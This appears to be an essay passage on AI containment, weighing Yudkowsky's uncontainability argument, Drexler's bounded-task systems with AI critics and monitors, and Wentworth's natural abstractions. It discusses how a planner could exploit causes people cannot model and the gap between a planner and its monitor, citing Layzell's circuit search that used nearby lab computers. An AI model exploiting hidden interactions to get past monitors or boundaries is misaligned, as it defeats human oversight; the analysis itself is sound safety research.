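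Yudkowsky's boldest claim concerns plans that work through causes people cannot model at all. According to *Strong uncontainability*, for most real problems, the best solutions that use today's science are ones that people in the 10th century could not have verified. The comparison is fair, since nobody then could have checked a plan that depended on radio waves, but it does not show how many such causes remain undiscovered. The argument rests partly on how complicated and poorly known some domains are, such as human psychology. Psychology is more likely to hold surprises than the behaviour of a wall, and Wimsatt counted it among the causal thickets.

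The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story of the evolved radio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to warn that a search may use materials in ways its designers never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) used a chess comparison to argue that superintelligent machines would defeat humanity as easily as programs now defeat the best players. A Lawfare review quotes their definition of superintelligence as something that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. But chess programs win using moves that are open to both players. If a planner could beat people in this way, people would still lose even if every familiar boundary held. The comparison therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion but not the claim that domains would dissolve.

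The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the danger depends on how people organise the work. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of superintelligence usually picture a single mind pursuing its own goals, an idea taken from idealised models of human decision makers. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes dividing large projects among many AI systems. Some would compete to suggest plans, people would choose among the plans with help from AI critics, and specialised systems would carry out tasks with fixed scopes and budgets. Drexler accepted that a system with open-ended goals might gather resources and get around constraints, but he argued that a system with a bounded task has no such incentive, because doing the task well means using fewer resources.

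This is a good reason to expect that such a system won't spread without limit, but it may still cross the boundaries people have in mind. Layzell's search for an oscillator had a bounded task, yet some of its circuits used computers elsewhere in the laboratory. A limit on resources may not prevent this, because a system may use a hidden interaction precisely because it needs few resources.

The critics and monitors that Drexler proposed are a better safeguard here. He argued that they can be as capable as the systems they check. A monitor with as fine a model as the planner's can notice an interaction that people would miss, so the gap that matters is between the planner and its monitor. The monitor may still have to find one loophole among millions of possible plans, but it can start from the plan the planner has proposed.

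John Wentworth's hypothesis that different learners use similar summaries suggests a milder outcome. If distant things affect one another in only a few ways, a planner that wants to influence a distant domain has to work through those channels, and people probably know many of them already. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth hoped for an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the natural summaries in any environment. Such a tool could test familiar boundaries by showing which variables carry influence across them.

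Even if Wentworth's hypothesis is right and the theorem on natural latents applies, a planner with a finer model could share all of our broad categories and still use details that we leave out. The hypothesis does suggest that people could learn many of the planner's variables, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. But researchers had prepared those lessons, and people who face an unfamiliar planner may have to act before anyone has prepared similar ones.
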